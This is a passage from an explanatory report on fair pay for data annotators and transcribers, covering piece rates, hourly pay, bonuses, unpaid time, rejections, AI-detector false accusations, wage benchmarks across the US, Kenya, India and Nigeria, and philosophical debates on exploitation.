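To get a cleaner figure, the researchers watched three of the transcribers work in an office for a day. The transcribers took 26 to 36 hours per hour of audio, averaging about 30. One corrected 57 segments an hour in the office and 35 at home, while another corrected 66 in both places. Better electricity and internet may explain the improvement, but people may also work faster when senior scientists are in the room.

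An hour of English audio usually takes a professional three to six hours to transcribe, according to industry figures that Diarra and colleagues quote, and costs $90 to $180 in the United States. If an hour of Bambara audio takes 36 hours to transcribe, the same price would work out to $2.50 to $5 per hour of work. The transcriber would get even less if a company took a share. Diarra and colleagues say they paid their transcribers fairly but do not give the amount.

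If the team's dialect were as slow to correct as Bambara, the 50 hours of audio would take 1,800 hours of work instead of 200. At $12 an hour, wages would total $21,600 instead of $2,400. The vendor's $3,000 quote would pay $1.67 per hour worked instead of $15. A pilot could reveal this cheaply, because even at that speed one person could correct ten minutes of audio in six hours.

### Why one price per clip pays people so differently

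The Bambara transcribers' speeds ranged from 21.1 to 65.9 segments an hour. Suppose a team wants to pay them $5 an hour through a fixed price per segment. (The $5 is only for illustration, since choosing the hourly target is a separate decision.) The price depends on whose time the team uses:

| Basis for the price | Price per segment | Slowest person earns | Fastest person earns | Cost of 10,000 segments |
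|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time, 80 seconds | 11.1 cents | $2.35 an hour | $7.32 an hour | $1,110 |
| Mean time, 94 seconds | 13.1 cents | $2.76 an hour | $8.63 an hour | $1,310 |
| Start of the slowest quarter, 103 seconds | 14.3 cents | $3.01 an hour | $9.41 an hour | $1,430 |
| Slowest person's time, 171 seconds | 23.7 cents | $5.00 an hour | $15.62 an hour | $2,370 |

A price based on the median time leaves half the transcribers earning less than $5 an hour. The mean time is higher because two people took about twice as long as most of the others. If everyone does the same number of segments, a price based on the mean gives the group $5 an hour overall, but four of the ten still earn less. A price based on the 75th percentile leaves two below $5. Only the highest price brings everyone up to $5, and it costs more than twice as much as the median price.

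Before paying that much, the team should check that the person who appears slowest really is slow. Here, that transcriber's page stayed open for 15.1 hours a day. If they worked for only eight of those hours, their true speed was about 40 segments an hour, close to the middle of the group.

*I'm Not Mad* used a rule similar to the one in the third row, setting the price after the pilot so that about 75% of the pilot tasks would have paid more than $15 an hour. Counting tasks protects workers less than counting people, because fast workers do more tasks. If the fastest half of the workers complete three-quarters of the tasks, a price can meet this rule while everyone in the slower half earns less than $15 an hour.

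A team can also correct a bad estimate afterwards. When Schroeder and colleagues found that their annotation task took longer than expected, they raised the pay to the $12 an hour they had planned.

### Hourly pay, top-ups and bonuses

Hourly pay gives fast and slow workers the same hourly wage, and nobody earns more by rushing through a difficult clip. At $5 an hour, the 10,000 Bambara segments would cost $1,310 if each person did 1,000. But the team has to trust or check everyone's hours, and checking can turn into the kind of monitoring that makes people jiggle a mouse to look active.

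Under a piece rate with a top-up, the team pays per segment and makes up the difference for anyone who falls below the hourly minimum. With the price based on the mean, four transcribers would need top-ups totalling about $215, bringing the cost to $1,520. The fastest person would still earn $8.63 an hour. The team only has to check the hours of people who need a top-up. But those people have no financial reason to speed up unless they can pass 38 segments an hour, and everyone above that speed still has a reason to hurry.

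A team can add a quality bonus to either arrangement. The bonus should not count towards the minimum wage, because anyone who missed the bonus would then earn less than the minimum.

Hourly pay is the better choice for the ten verifiers because some calls will be far harder to correct than others, and the group is small enough for the team to talk to anyone whose hours look odd. A piece rate with a top-up is easier to run on an open platform with hundreds of strangers.

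### How much time goes unpaid

Hara and colleagues collected their records between 2014 and 2017 through a browser plug-in that Mechanical Turk workers chose to install. The platform has since closed, but few other studies have measured unpaid time so closely. Only 4% of the workers earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

Most of the unpaid time came from tasks that workers started but gave back without submitting. These made up 13% of tasks but 32% of the recorded hours, and leaving them out would make hourly earnings look 47% higher. Half of these tasks lasted under 28 seconds, but the average was over six minutes because a few very long ones account for most of the hours. Some of the workers on those long tasks may have walked away, so the true loss may be smaller. The records don't show why people gave tasks back, but unclear instructions and broken pages are plausible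 reasons that a client could fix.

The average client paid $11.58 an hour for completed work, but the median wage was $2 an hour because a small number of low-paying clients posted a huge share of the tasks. Transcribing text from images, for example, paid a median of $1.13 an hour. Workers could earn more by finding better-paying clients, but they weren't paid for the time they spent searching.

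More recent figures come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a September 2025 report by AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company, and the campaign group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. But two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, a quarter spent more than eight, and only 30% said they were paid for this time. For someone on the median wage and hours, three unpaid hours would reduce the effective wage to $13.59, and eight to $11.76.

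Preparation was also often unpaid, with 53% of workers receiving nothing for qualification tests and 26% receiving nothing for training. Independent contractors had a higher median wage than part-time employees ($20.50 compared with $14.60), but 56% of contractors had unpaid training, compared with 25% of employees. The contractors' pay advantage is therefore smaller when all their hours are counted.

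Time limits can have the same effect. A worker at the vendor Telus described five-minute limits on reviewing videos that could last three hours. Anyone who took ten minutes got paid for five. A former worker on Scale AI's Outlier platform described tasks in which workers had two hours to provoke a model into a bad answer and were paid nothing if they failed.

The survey cannot show how common these problems are across the industry. AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested the questionnaire on union members and then distributed it through social media and workers' networks, which probably attracted people with complaints. Only 22 respondents had ever calculated their effective wage, and 73% of them believed they had at some point earned less than the minimum wage.

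Prices per task reveal little until they are converted to hourly wages. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Colombia who works for five platforms and earns between 5 and 25 cents per task. At 5 cents, a 20-second task pays $9 an hour and a five-minute task pays 60 cents an hour. In the same article, Ephantus Kanyugi of Kenya's Data Labelers Association complains about Remotasks, which reportedly pays around one cent for tasks that can take hours. Its owner, Scale AI, says that its hourly rates match or exceed local minimum wages. Outsiders would need records of the total time workers spend to settle the matter.

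### Does higher pay improve the work?

Higher pay gets more work done. In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts paid people at different rates to put jumbled traffic-camera pictures back in order. Watts told The Penn Gazette that the amount of work people agreed to do rose linearly with pay, but their accuracy did not improve. Mason and Watts suggested that better-paid workers also came to think their work was worth more, and so felt no better rewarded than the others. They also found that paying for a completed quota produced better work for less money than paying for each item.

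Later experiments on accuracy disagreed. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022), which presents a toolkit for crowdsourced data, lists studies in which higher pay improved quality, studies in which it made no difference, and one in which quality rose and then fell. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, offer a good explanation of the conflict. They ran experiments on Mechanical Turk with a base payment of 50 cents and a possible extra dollar, and the result depended on the task:

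| Task | Workers | Extra $1 for good work | Extra $1 with no conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find 20 spelling errors in an article | 1,000 | 1.3 more errors found | 1.3 more errors found |
| Spot differences between pictures | 800 invited | Highest accuracy of all groups | Better than base pay alone |
| Transcribe handwriting | 220 | No clear change | Not tested |
| Transcribe short clips of accented speech | 400 | No clear change | Not tested |

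Ho and colleagues propose that money helps only when trying harder leads to better work. In the spelling task, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more errors found. In the speech task, workers got only 75% of the words right, but those who spent longer were no more accurate, probably because they were limited by how well they could understand the accents. In the handwriting task, workers were already 95% accurate, so they had little room to improve.

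These links between time and accuracy are correlations, but the team can check for them cheaply in the pilot by paying everyone a fixed amount and plotting each person's time against their accuracy. If slower people are no more accurate, a bonus is unlikely to help. The result is hard to predict for the dialect recordings, because correcting a draft involves both proofreading and listening. Extra effort might help a verifier notice that "gas" has become "glass", but it will not make a muffled surname clearer.

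The size and conditions of the bonus also mattered. A five-cent bonus had no effect, and a bonus that required people to find every error others had found worked no better than no bonus. In the picture task, people worked equally well whether they learned about the extra dollar before or after accepting the job.

Conditional bonuses cost less than raising everyone's pay. In the spelling task, they produced about the same improvement as giving everyone the extra dollar, but the average payment was 97 cents instead of $1.50. That average means only 47% of the workers earned the bonus. The client saved money because the rest did not, though some of them had presumably tried hard. Such a scheme is fair only if the base payment is a decent wage for the time the task takes.

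### Clear rules compared with a bonus

In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) tested pay and instructions together. They asked 307 people on Prolific to judge whether 100 building entrances were accessible to wheelchair users. One group got only a general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Another got precise rules, for instance that a lip of up to two centimetres is acceptable and that a ramp must have a handrail. A third got incomplete rules. Half of each group could also earn a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

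Accuracy was 74.9% with the general standard, 76.8% with incomplete rules and 85.6% with full rules. The bonus raised accuracy by only about two percentage points, from 78.2% to 80.1%. The gain was statistically clear only among people who had the full rules. People with the rules also reported difficulty with fewer images.

The advantage of the rules comes partly from the experiment's design. A researcher prepared the answer key by applying the full rules, so someone with only the general standard could judge a ramp without a handrail sensibly and still be marked wrong. But most clients also want annotators to apply a particular definition, and the experiment suggests they should write it down before spending money on bonuses.

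It is harder to judge how generous the bonus was, because Laux and colleagues describe the base pay both as £4.50 an hour and as £4.50 for a task that took under five minutes on average, which would be about £58 an hour. If the second figure is right, we can learn little from the experiment about people on low wages.

The bonus also made people 27% slower, which lowers the hourly wage from a fixed base payment by 21%. Anyone who misses the bonus bears that whole loss. As with other ten-item tests, luck plays a large part in who passes. Someone who gets only 75% of answers right on average still wins the bonus 53% of the time. A team that offers a bonus should check more than ten answers and allow for the extra time in the base pay.

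The check questions should also be chosen carefully. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) modelled an annotator who decides how hard to work when the company can see only a sample of the answers. Because the annotator responds to the test, adding questions helps less than one would expect from ordinary statistics. The company's loss falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of check questions, so going from 25 questions to 100 cuts the loss by a little more than half.

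The model implies that good check questions look like ordinary items and have nearly certain answers. In an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, such questions were a better measure of how carefully people worked than standard attention checks, which tell the reader to pick a particular answer. The experiment tested ways of awarding a bonus, not different levels of pay.

### Do better-paid annotators stay?

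The evidence on retention is the weakest. People paid higher rates in the traffic-picture experiment kept working for longer, but the experiment covered only a single job. Ho and colleagues found no significant difference in how many people finished under each payment scheme, but their tasks took only minutes. None of these experiments followed annotators for months to see whether better pay kept them from leaving. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, the median worker had been with their employer for a year, but without a comparison group the survey cannot show how pay affected retention.

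Retention could still be worth a lot on a long project. *I'm Not Mad* examined tens of thousands of responses by hand to find 834 reliable workers and needed them for several months, so some of that screening work was lost each time one left. For ten verifiers who each work 20 hours, the saving would be small.

A wage floor should not depend on whether higher pay improves the data. Better data is a welcome result of higher pay on some tasks, but in the one experiment that tested this with transcribers, higher pay did not make them more accurate. A team that justified fair wages only by data quality would therefore have a poor argument for paying transcribers well, even though they still have to live on what they earn.

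### When a team may refuse to pay

On average, workers lose little time to rejected tasks. Hara and colleagues could see the outcome of fewer than a third of the tasks in the Mechanical Turk records, and clients had rejected only 0.6% of those. But a rejection lowers the worker's approval rating, and many clients hire only people with high ratings. Some workers may have returned tasks unpaid to avoid a rejection.

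*Tactical Patterns for Grassroots Urban Repair* (2020) shows how an honest worker can be rejected. Some participants misunderstood a compulsory validation step, probably because the researchers had called it "practice". One wrote that Mechanical Turk was their only income and that they could not afford a rejection. The researchers let people who contacted them complete the step, then reversed their rejections. The other rejections presumably stood. A team that finds a fault in its own instructions should reverse every rejection the fault caused.

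A client can guarantee base pay and use a bonus to encourage care, at least on tasks where effort matters. In the spelling experiment, Ho and colleagues promised some workers their base pay if they found a single error. Without a bonus, these workers found 1.5 fewer errors than people who had no such promise, perhaps because the others feared rejection. That result is a serious argument for keeping the threat of rejection, but the promise made no significant difference when a bonus for good work was available.

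A team also needs to separate the decision to use someone's work from the decision to pay for it. *POQue* (2022), a dataset about the outcomes of events in stories, dropped the work of 26 people. Its researchers judged that ten had made no honest attempt and that the other 16 had tried but could not follow the instructions even after repeated feedback. They paid everyone who had worked in good faith, including people whose answers they did not use.

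Dementieva, Sukhodolskaya and Fraser (2025), in *CROSSNEWS-UA*, hired people on the platform Toloka to compare pairs of news articles in Ukrainian and other languages. They paid 26 cents for each accepted comparison, which took about nine minutes. That is $1.72 an hour, when Ukraine's minimum wage was $1.12. If the majority of annotators disagreed with someone's answer but the person had written a valid explanation, they paid 15 cents. This partial payment comes to 99 cents an hour, below the minimum wage.

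Judging from the project's budget, there were roughly 870 of these partial payments and 1,250 full ones, for an average of about $1.40 an hour. That is still above the minimum, before counting the unpaid training. But a person who often held the minority view could have earned less than the minimum while doing honest work. Paying the full 26 cents for every valid explanation would have cost less than $100 more.

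Fewer than 10% of the rejected annotators' tasks led to an appeal, which Dementieva and colleagues take as a sign that their quality control worked. They may be right, and workers rated the project very highly. But a low appeal rate is weak evidence that the rejections were correct, because an appeal over 26 cents is hardly worth ten minutes of a worker's time. The team can learn more by having someone recheck a random sample of rejections.

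For the 50 hours of recordings, a fair procedure could work like this:

1. The team withholds pay only if there was no real attempt, for example if a verifier submitted untouched drafts without playing the audio.
2. It sends the verifier the clips in question and the specific reason within a week.
3. The verifier can explain, or redo the work if the instructions were unclear.
4. Any appeal goes to the project's complaints contact, who had no part in the original decision.
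5. If the verifier wins, the team pays at once and restores any lost rating or access to work.

The same procedure should apply to suspensions, which can cost workers far more than one rejected batch. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 31% of workers had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid during the suspension. One former Outlier worker lost three months of work, received what looked like an automated reply from support, and regained access only because a manager intervened.

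### Disputed accusations of using AI

Some annotators hand their work to a model, and a team paying for human judgment has good reason to object. But it is difficult to prove that an annotator used a model. The most useful error rates come from academic peer review, where conferences have tried to enforce similar rules.

*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested reviews that people had written and then polished with a model. The detection program Pangram classified about 3% of them as fully AI-generated. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) notes that even low error rates would lead to hundreds of wrongful accusations at a large conference.

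Annotation projects can reach similar numbers because each person submits many texts. Suppose 200 annotators each write ten explanations and polish them with a model, which the rules allow. If the detector wrongly flags 3% of texts and its mistakes are independent, each annotator has a 26% chance of at least one false flag, so about 52 of them would be wrongly flagged. The study's reviews were about 350 words long, and the rate of false flags could be quite different for a two-sentence comment.

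Several flags against the same person are stronger evidence than one, but not by as much as it seems, because a detector may make the same mistake about that person's style every time. People who write in a second language may also rely more on polishing tools, so a careless rule could harm them most.

The team should state in advance which tools people may use, such as spelling checkers or translation software, and treat a flag as a reason to look further. It can then ask the annotator, in paid time, to explain a few answers or do some similar items on a call. If the evidence remains unclear, the team should pay the annotator, even if it decides not to use the answers.

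AI-text detectors are no use for the dialect transcripts, because the verifier starts from a machine draft and the words are the caller's. Playback records are more informative. If they show no playback for a ten-second clip that a verifier corrected, the team can ask why, though the verifier may have an innocent explanation, such as having played the whole call in another window.

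## Setting fair rates across countries and skill levels

With a pilot and honest timesheets, the team can work out what a verifier earns per hour, but it still has to decide what that figure should be. Suppose the 50 hours of recordings are in a Somali dialect. Five of the ten verifiers live in the United States, where the university is, and five in Nairobi, which has a large Somali-speaking community. They all correct the same kind of clips with the same style guide, but a dollar buys far more in Nairobi.

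### Five benchmarks for an hourly wage

The local minimum wage is the easiest benchmark to defend in public, because a government chose it, local employers have to pay it, and a client that follows it does not impose foreign ideas about wages on another country. The main objection is that governments often set it at a level the poorest employers can afford, which may be too little to live on.

The right minimum can also be hard to find. The Kenya Gazette's *The Regulation of Wages (General) (Amendment) Order, 2026* (2026) has no entry for annotators, so the team has to pick the closest occupation. The minimum for a general clerk in Nairobi is 250.38 shillings an hour, 1,336.43 a day or 27,796.51 a month, before a housing allowance. The monthly rate comes to about 143 shillings an hour over the normal 45-hour week given in WageIndicator's *Minimum Wage* (2026). A verifier who works only 20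 hours should get the hourly rate, which is 76% higher than the monthly rate's hourly equivalent.

A living wage is based on what a household needs. Researchers add up the cost of food, housing and other basics for a typical family, allow for taxes and small emergencies, and divide the total among the adults who work. This makes it the best of the five at preventing poverty, but the result depends on how many children the researchers assume and what standard of living they consider decent. It also ignores skill, so beginners and experts have the same living wage. The Living Wage Calculator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put the US figure for 2022 at $25.02 an hour for each of two working adults with two children, more than three times the federal minimum of $7.25. *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide* (Dragstra, 2026) describes WageIndicator's "Living Tariff",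 a pay floor for freelancers based on the cost of living.

Paying the local market rate lets a fixed budget employ more people. It also avoids drawing teachers and nurses away from jobs their neighbours depend on, and lets people with rare skills earn more. But a competitive market can still pay badly when thousands of people with few alternatives want the same tasks. Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026), in *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, note that research and press reports often find that data workers in the global South earn less than the minimum wage. A client that pays the market rate there may therefore be underpaying too.

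Some clients base pay on their own country's minimum wage. The argument for this is that a university would have to pay an employee at home at least this much, and should not avoid the rule by hiring online. The approach also works on platforms that hide where workers live. The objection is that the client's location has nothing to do with the worker's needs or skills. Under this rule, a university in Nairobi could hire an American for $1.93 an hour.

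Finally, the client can pay one rate worldwide. A corrected transcript is worth the same to the team wherever the verifier lives, and most people accept equal pay for equal work within a single office. One rate also removes the reason to fake a location, a practice that supports a black market in accounts on platforms that pay by country. The rate is hard to choose, because one high enough for an American to live on means the budget pays for fewer hours of work, while a low one does little for people in expensive places.

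### The benchmarks in two countries

The table assumes that verifiers in each country do 100 of the 200 hours of corrections, that a dollar buys 130 Kenyan shillings, and that the Americans live in a state where the minimum wage is no higher than the federal one. The US market rate is the median from the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey. For Kenya, Perrigo reported that Sama's workers on the OpenAI project took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour in 2021 and 2022, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour.

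| Benchmark | United States | Nairobi | Cost of 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local legal minimum | $7.25 | $1.93 | $918 |
| Local living wage | $25.02 | $1.97 (placeholder) | $2,699 |
| Local market rate | $15.00 | About $2.00 | $1,700 |
| Client's own minimum | $7.25 | $7.25 | $1,450 |
| One rate worldwide | $25.02 | $25.02 | $5,004 |

The living wage for Nairobi is a placeholder based on a round 50,000 shillings a month for each full-time earner. The team should replace it with a current local estimate from WageIndicator before setting a rate. For the single worldwide rate, the table uses the higher of the two living wages because anything lower would be less than a living wage for the American verifiers.

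The choice of benchmark matters most in Nairobi, where the highest rate is 13 times the lowest, compared with about three and a half times in the United States. Of the rates that would be generous to the Kenyan verifiers, the client's own minimum costs the least, but it would pay the Americans less than a third of a living wage.

### Adjusting for purchasing power

A team can also try to give everyone the same standard of living by using the purchasing-power parity (PPP) rates that the World Bank publishes. The PPP rate for Kenya is the number of shillings that buys there what one dollar buys in the United States. Because rent, food and services are cheaper in Kenya, this rate is well below the 130 shillings a bank would pay for a dollar.

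Equivalent wage in dollars = US wage × PPP rate ÷ market exchange rate

Suppose the PPP rate is 50, a round number for illustration. An American wage of $25.02 then has the same buying power as 25.02 × 50 = 1,251 shillings, which costs the team 1,251 ÷ 130 = $9.62. All 200 hours would cost $3,464. By the same method, a Nairobi clerk's minimum wage of 250.38 shillings, worth $1.93 at the market exchange rate, buys about what $5.01 would in the United States.

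PPP is an average for a whole country and a whole basket of goods. Living in Nairobi costs more than living in a Kenyan village, and a laptop costs about as much in Kenya as in Ohio. A verifier on $9.62 an hour would have to work 52 hours to buy a $500 laptop, compared with 20 hours for a colleague on $25.02. Converting by PPP also doesn't correct an unfair American starting wage. If the team starts from $7.25, workers in other countries will get the same low standard of living that $7.25 provides in the United States.

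### What GENDIS paid in India, Kenya and Nigeria

*GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, October 2026) presents 9,600 YouTube comments, 3,200 from each of three countries, labelled for whether they refer to gender and, if so, whether they treat it negatively, positively or neutrally. Three annotators in each country labelled that country's comments. Their pay followed an institution's daily rates for short-term consultants, which vary by country and seniority.

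Koch and colleagues do not say how many hours are in a working day, so the table uses an assumed eight-hour day. That is the normal day for daily-paid workers under India's new wage rules, according to KPMG (2026). It is also the usual weekday in Kenya.

| Country | Pay per day | Pay per hour | Local minimum per day | Pay as a share of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 400 rupees ($4.40) | $0.55 | 478 rupees (lowest central rate) | 84% |
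| India | 400 rupees ($4.40) | $0.55 | 781–1,008 rupees (clerical work) | 40–51% |
| Kenya | 1,360–1,808 shillings ($10.47–$13.92) | $1.31–$1.74 | 868 shillings (Nairobi labourer) | 157–208% |
| Kenya | 1,360–1,808 shillings ($10.47–$13.92) | $1.31–$1.74 | 1,336 shillings (Nairobi clerk) | 102–135% |
| Nigeria | 11,775 naira ($8.60) | $1.08 | About 2,700–3,200 naira | 370–440% |

India has many minimum wages, some set by the central government and others by the states. The lowest central rate was 465 rupees before April 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *India Updates Central Sphere Minimum Wages April 1, 2026* (2026). This rate applies to unskilled farm workers, as SCC Online's *Revised Variable Dearness Allowance Rates* shows, but it is still more than the annotators received. The clerical rates in the order for construction and maintenance, reproduced by staffnews.in, rise with the size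 of the city. In Madhya Pradesh, the state minimum is 478 rupees for unskilled workers and 582 for skilled ones, according to King Stubb & Kasiva's *Revision of Minimum Wages in Madhya Pradesh* (2026).

This doesn't prove that anyone broke the law. The central rules cover railways, mines, banks and bodies under the national government's authority, according to PRS Legislative Research, and the annotators were apparently consultants. The comparison also depends on the assumed length of a paid day. The Indian rate would meet the lowest central minimum if the day lasted less than six hours and 40 minutes, but would match the clerical rate in the largest cities only if it lasted little more than three hours.

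The Kenyan result depends on the type of contract. Under a daily contract, even the lower rate is just above a Nairobi clerk's minimum, though perhaps not once an employer adds the housing allowance. Under an hourly contract, both rates are below the clerk's minimum of 250.38 shillings. The table uses Kenya's new minimums, which took effect in May 2026. Before then, a labourer's monthly minimum was about 11% lower, so the annotators' pay compares better with the minimum if they finished the work earlier.

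Nigeria's national minimum wage is 70,000 naira a month under a 2024 law, and the daily range in the table comes from dividing it by 26 or 22 working days. Nigerian annotators earned about four times their national minimum for the same task that paid Indian annotators less than theirs. No single benchmark produces this pattern, which seems to come from a consultancy pay scale that nobody checked against local wages.

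The reported working time may also be too low. Koch and colleagues put it at 10 to 12 hours per annotator, or 11 to 14 seconds per comment, including mixed-language comments that some annotators had to translate. If the average was 20 seconds, the job took almost 18 hours, and anyone paid for only 12 hours earned a third less per hour than the table shows.

Raising all three Indian annotators' pay to the clerical rate for the largest cities would have added only about $25 to $30 to the cost of the whole project, based on the reported hours. A grant large enough to fund the collection of 1.7 billion comments could have covered that. Koch and colleagues do deserve credit for publishing figures that many projects leave out.

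### CrossNews-UA and SEA-NLI

Dementieva and colleagues set their rates for comparing news articles to balance a limited grant against fair wages, using Ukraine's minimum wage of $1.12 an hour as the standard. But the project selected people by language, so some of those who compared Ukrainian and Polish articles may have been living in Poland, where the minimum wage is several times higher. A team that uses a local benchmark has to ask people where they live rather than infer it from their language.

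The project spent $464 in total. At the reported nine minutes per comparison, the main task took about 320 hours, so paying the US federal minimum wage would have cost about $2,300. That is a serious increase for a small research grant, unlike the $30 increase in India. Paying twice the Ukrainian minimum wage would have cost about $720 and still covered workers who lost time to unpaid training.

At the other extreme, *SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) paid $17 an hour to annotators from eight Southeast Asian countries. The annotators, mostly students at local universities, checked whether one sentence follows from another when the answer depends on local culture. One example requires knowing that Golden Pillow is a variety of Thai durian. The paper describes the pay as higher than the usual market rate, and in some of the countries it was much higher. In Cambodia, where the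 minimum wage for garment workers is a little over $200 a month, an annotator could earn that much in about 13 hours. In Singapore, $17 an hour is much closer to ordinary pay.

SEA-NLI paid about 31 times as much per hour as GENDIS paid in India. Both projects hired native speakers, many of them students, to judge short texts that need local knowledge. SEA-NLI screened people more strictly, requiring a score over 80% on a test of logical relations. That cannot plausibly account for a 31-fold difference, which reflects the different rules the projects chose for setting pay.

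### Lawyers at $400 an hour

Recruiters were offering professionals far more than this in the month GENDIS appeared. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and $120 for software engineers. Advertised rates show what a few people might earn, not what most do.

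The top rate, the lawyer's $400, is about 730 times what GENDIS paid per hour in India. It is about 27 times the $15 median for ordinary data workers in the American survey, and that median is about 27 times the Indian rate. Measured in multiples, location and the factors that go with it contribute about as much to the gap as a law degree does.

Skill and scarcity explain much of the difference in pay between the lawyer and the ordinary American annotator. Few people can judge whether a model has applied civil rights law correctly. Those who can spent years and a lot of money learning how, and they could be charging clients for the same hour. AI companies compete for them, and experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, according to PYMNTS.

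Even among professionals, pay depends heavily on who is hiring. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares hourly rates on public job boards for roles open to US residents. On 4 December 2026, typical advertised pay in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. For the typical kind of work, the highest-paying platform advertised 4.35 times the rate of the lowest-paying one. These categories are broad, and a platform that wants surgeons will pay more than one that wants bookkeepers, but a professional who accepts the first offer may still be giving up a lot of money.

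Skill explains much less of the gap between the American median and the Indian rate. The Kenyan team on GENDIS included people with degrees in fields such as engineering and law, and earned at most $1.74 an hour. The project didn't use their legal training, so there was no reason to pay them like lawyers, but it did use their knowledge of Sheng, a Nairobi slang, and of Kenyan jokes and insults, which hardly anyone outside the region has. Because that knowledge is common in Nairobi, it pays little there.

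To check whether a pay difference reflects location or skill, a client can ask whether it would pay the same worker more if they moved to Boston. If it would, the difference reflects location, and the client should defend it on those grounds.

### Can a deal that helps both sides still exploit one of them?

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that one side of a deal can take unfair advantage of the other even when both gain and nobody has lied or made threats. Suppose a tow-truck owner finds a driver stuck in a snowstorm and demands ten times the normal price. The driver agrees and is better off than in the snow, but the owner has used an emergency to set the price. Similarly, a verifier in Nairobi who accepts $1.50 an hour presumably prefers it to the alternatives, but the client may still have taken unfair advantage of the verifier.

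Wertheimer judged whether a price was unfair by comparing it with what people would pay in a competitive market, where neither side can profit from the other's special weakness. He did not compare how much each side gains, because a stranded driver who might have frozen to death gains far more from a rescue than the truck owner who charges for it. By this test, a vendor exploits its staff if it cuts wages because it is the only employer in town with computers. But the test gives a strange result on a global platform where many clients and millions of workers compete, because even a low wage may be the competitive price and so not exploitative.

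Ruth Sample's *Exploitation: What It Is and Why It's Wrong* (2003) avoids this result by starting from respect. She argues that people can exploit others by ignoring their basic needs or by profiting from an injustice done to them, even when paying the market price. Her account fits most people's reaction to a 55-cent wage better than Wertheimer's does. It is harder to translate into a specific pay rate, although a living wage is a natural candidate.

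Matt Zwolinski defends a principle that threatens both accounts. Wertheimer had named it the nonworseness claim, which holds that a deal cannot be morally worse than no deal if it benefits both sides, both consent, and nobody else is harmed. Most people think the university does nothing wrong if it hires nobody in Kenya. Hiring someone at $1.50 leaves that person better off than hiring nobody, so the claim implies that it cannot be morally worse. Zwolinski used the claim in *The Ethics of Price Gouging* (2008) to defend sellers who raise prices after a disaster. In *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (2007), he argued that outsiders should be very reluctant to take away an option that a poor worker has chosen.

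One reply is that an act can be better than a permissible alternative and still be wrong. In *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017), Joe Horton imagines two children in a collapsing building. A passer-by can save one child or both, and will suffer the same terrible injury either way. Most people would say that the passer-by may stay outside, but that it would be wrong to go in and save only one child. Likewise, the university may be free not to hire in Nairobi and yet have a duty to pay fairly if it does hire there.

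The comparison is imperfect because saving the second child requires no further sacrifice, whereas paying higher wages does. Jeremy Snyder's *Needs Exploitation* (2008) offers a reason to accept some extra cost. Everyone has a duty to help people in need but is largely free to choose whom to help and how. Snyder argues that an employer has less of this freedom towards its own workers because they depend on it directly, so it should pay them a living wage where it reasonably can.

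Zwolinski could still answer that if critics condemn clients who pay little but ignore those who stay away, more clients will stay away. This is a serious warning, but whether it applies depends on what the client would do if it had to pay more. A company that can get its photographs labelled in any of 40 countries might leave, but a team that needs speakers of one dialect can't. The GENDIS team could not have replaced its Indian annotators with people elsewhere, and would hardly have dropped India to save $30. In such cases the realistic alternative to low pay is fair pay, so clients can't defend low pay as better than nothing.

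### Can the pay be too high?

Ethics boards often worry that pay is too high. The Common Rule requires researchers to minimise "coercion or undue influence" when they ask for consent. Many boards apply this to large payments, which they think could cloud people's judgment of the risks (undue inducement). A board might therefore object to $25 an hour in Nairobi, where 20 hours of corrections would bring in 65,000 shillings, more than two months' pay at a clerk's minimum wage.

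Emily Largent and Holly Fernandez Lynch criticise this reasoning in *Paying Research Participants* (2017). An offer of money is not coercive, because coercion involves a threat to make someone worse off. A payment is not undue just because it changes someone's mind, since pay is meant to do that in any job. It becomes a problem only if it leads people to misjudge the risks and accept something that is bad for them. A board that has already found the risks reasonable has removed most of that danger. Largent and Lynch argue that boards give too little attention to the possibility that participants are underpaid.

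The best experiment found no sign that higher payments blind people to risk. Halpern, Chowdhury and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness and Ethics of Incentives for Research Participation*, offered patients different sums to join two real clinical trials. In a trial on quitting smoking, 22% agreed with no payment, 36% for $200 and 47% for $500. In a trial that encouraged walking, payments of up to $300 made no clear difference. In both trials, people who thought the trial was risky did not appear to become less cautious as the payment rose. Both trials were fairly safe, so the result may not hold for more dangerous ones.

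High pay can make people more careful. In *Informative Inducement* (2010), Cryder, London and colleagues found that people assumed a better-paid study was riskier and spent longer reading about its risks. But an experiment by the economist Sandro Ambuehl gives some support to ethics boards that worry about high pay. People who were offered more money to eat insects were more likely to choose a video that made the case for eating them. That may be sensible if they already expected to accept, but a well-paid annotator might similarly skim the content warning.

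There is better evidence that money tempts people to hide things. Bentley and Thacker (2004) asked pharmacy students about imaginary drug trials. Higher payments did not seem to blind the students to the risks, but made them more willing to conceal prohibited activities. Annotators might similarly claim falsely to speak a dialect or hold a degree. A team that pays well above local rates should check skills carefully, which does far less harm than lowering everyone's wages.

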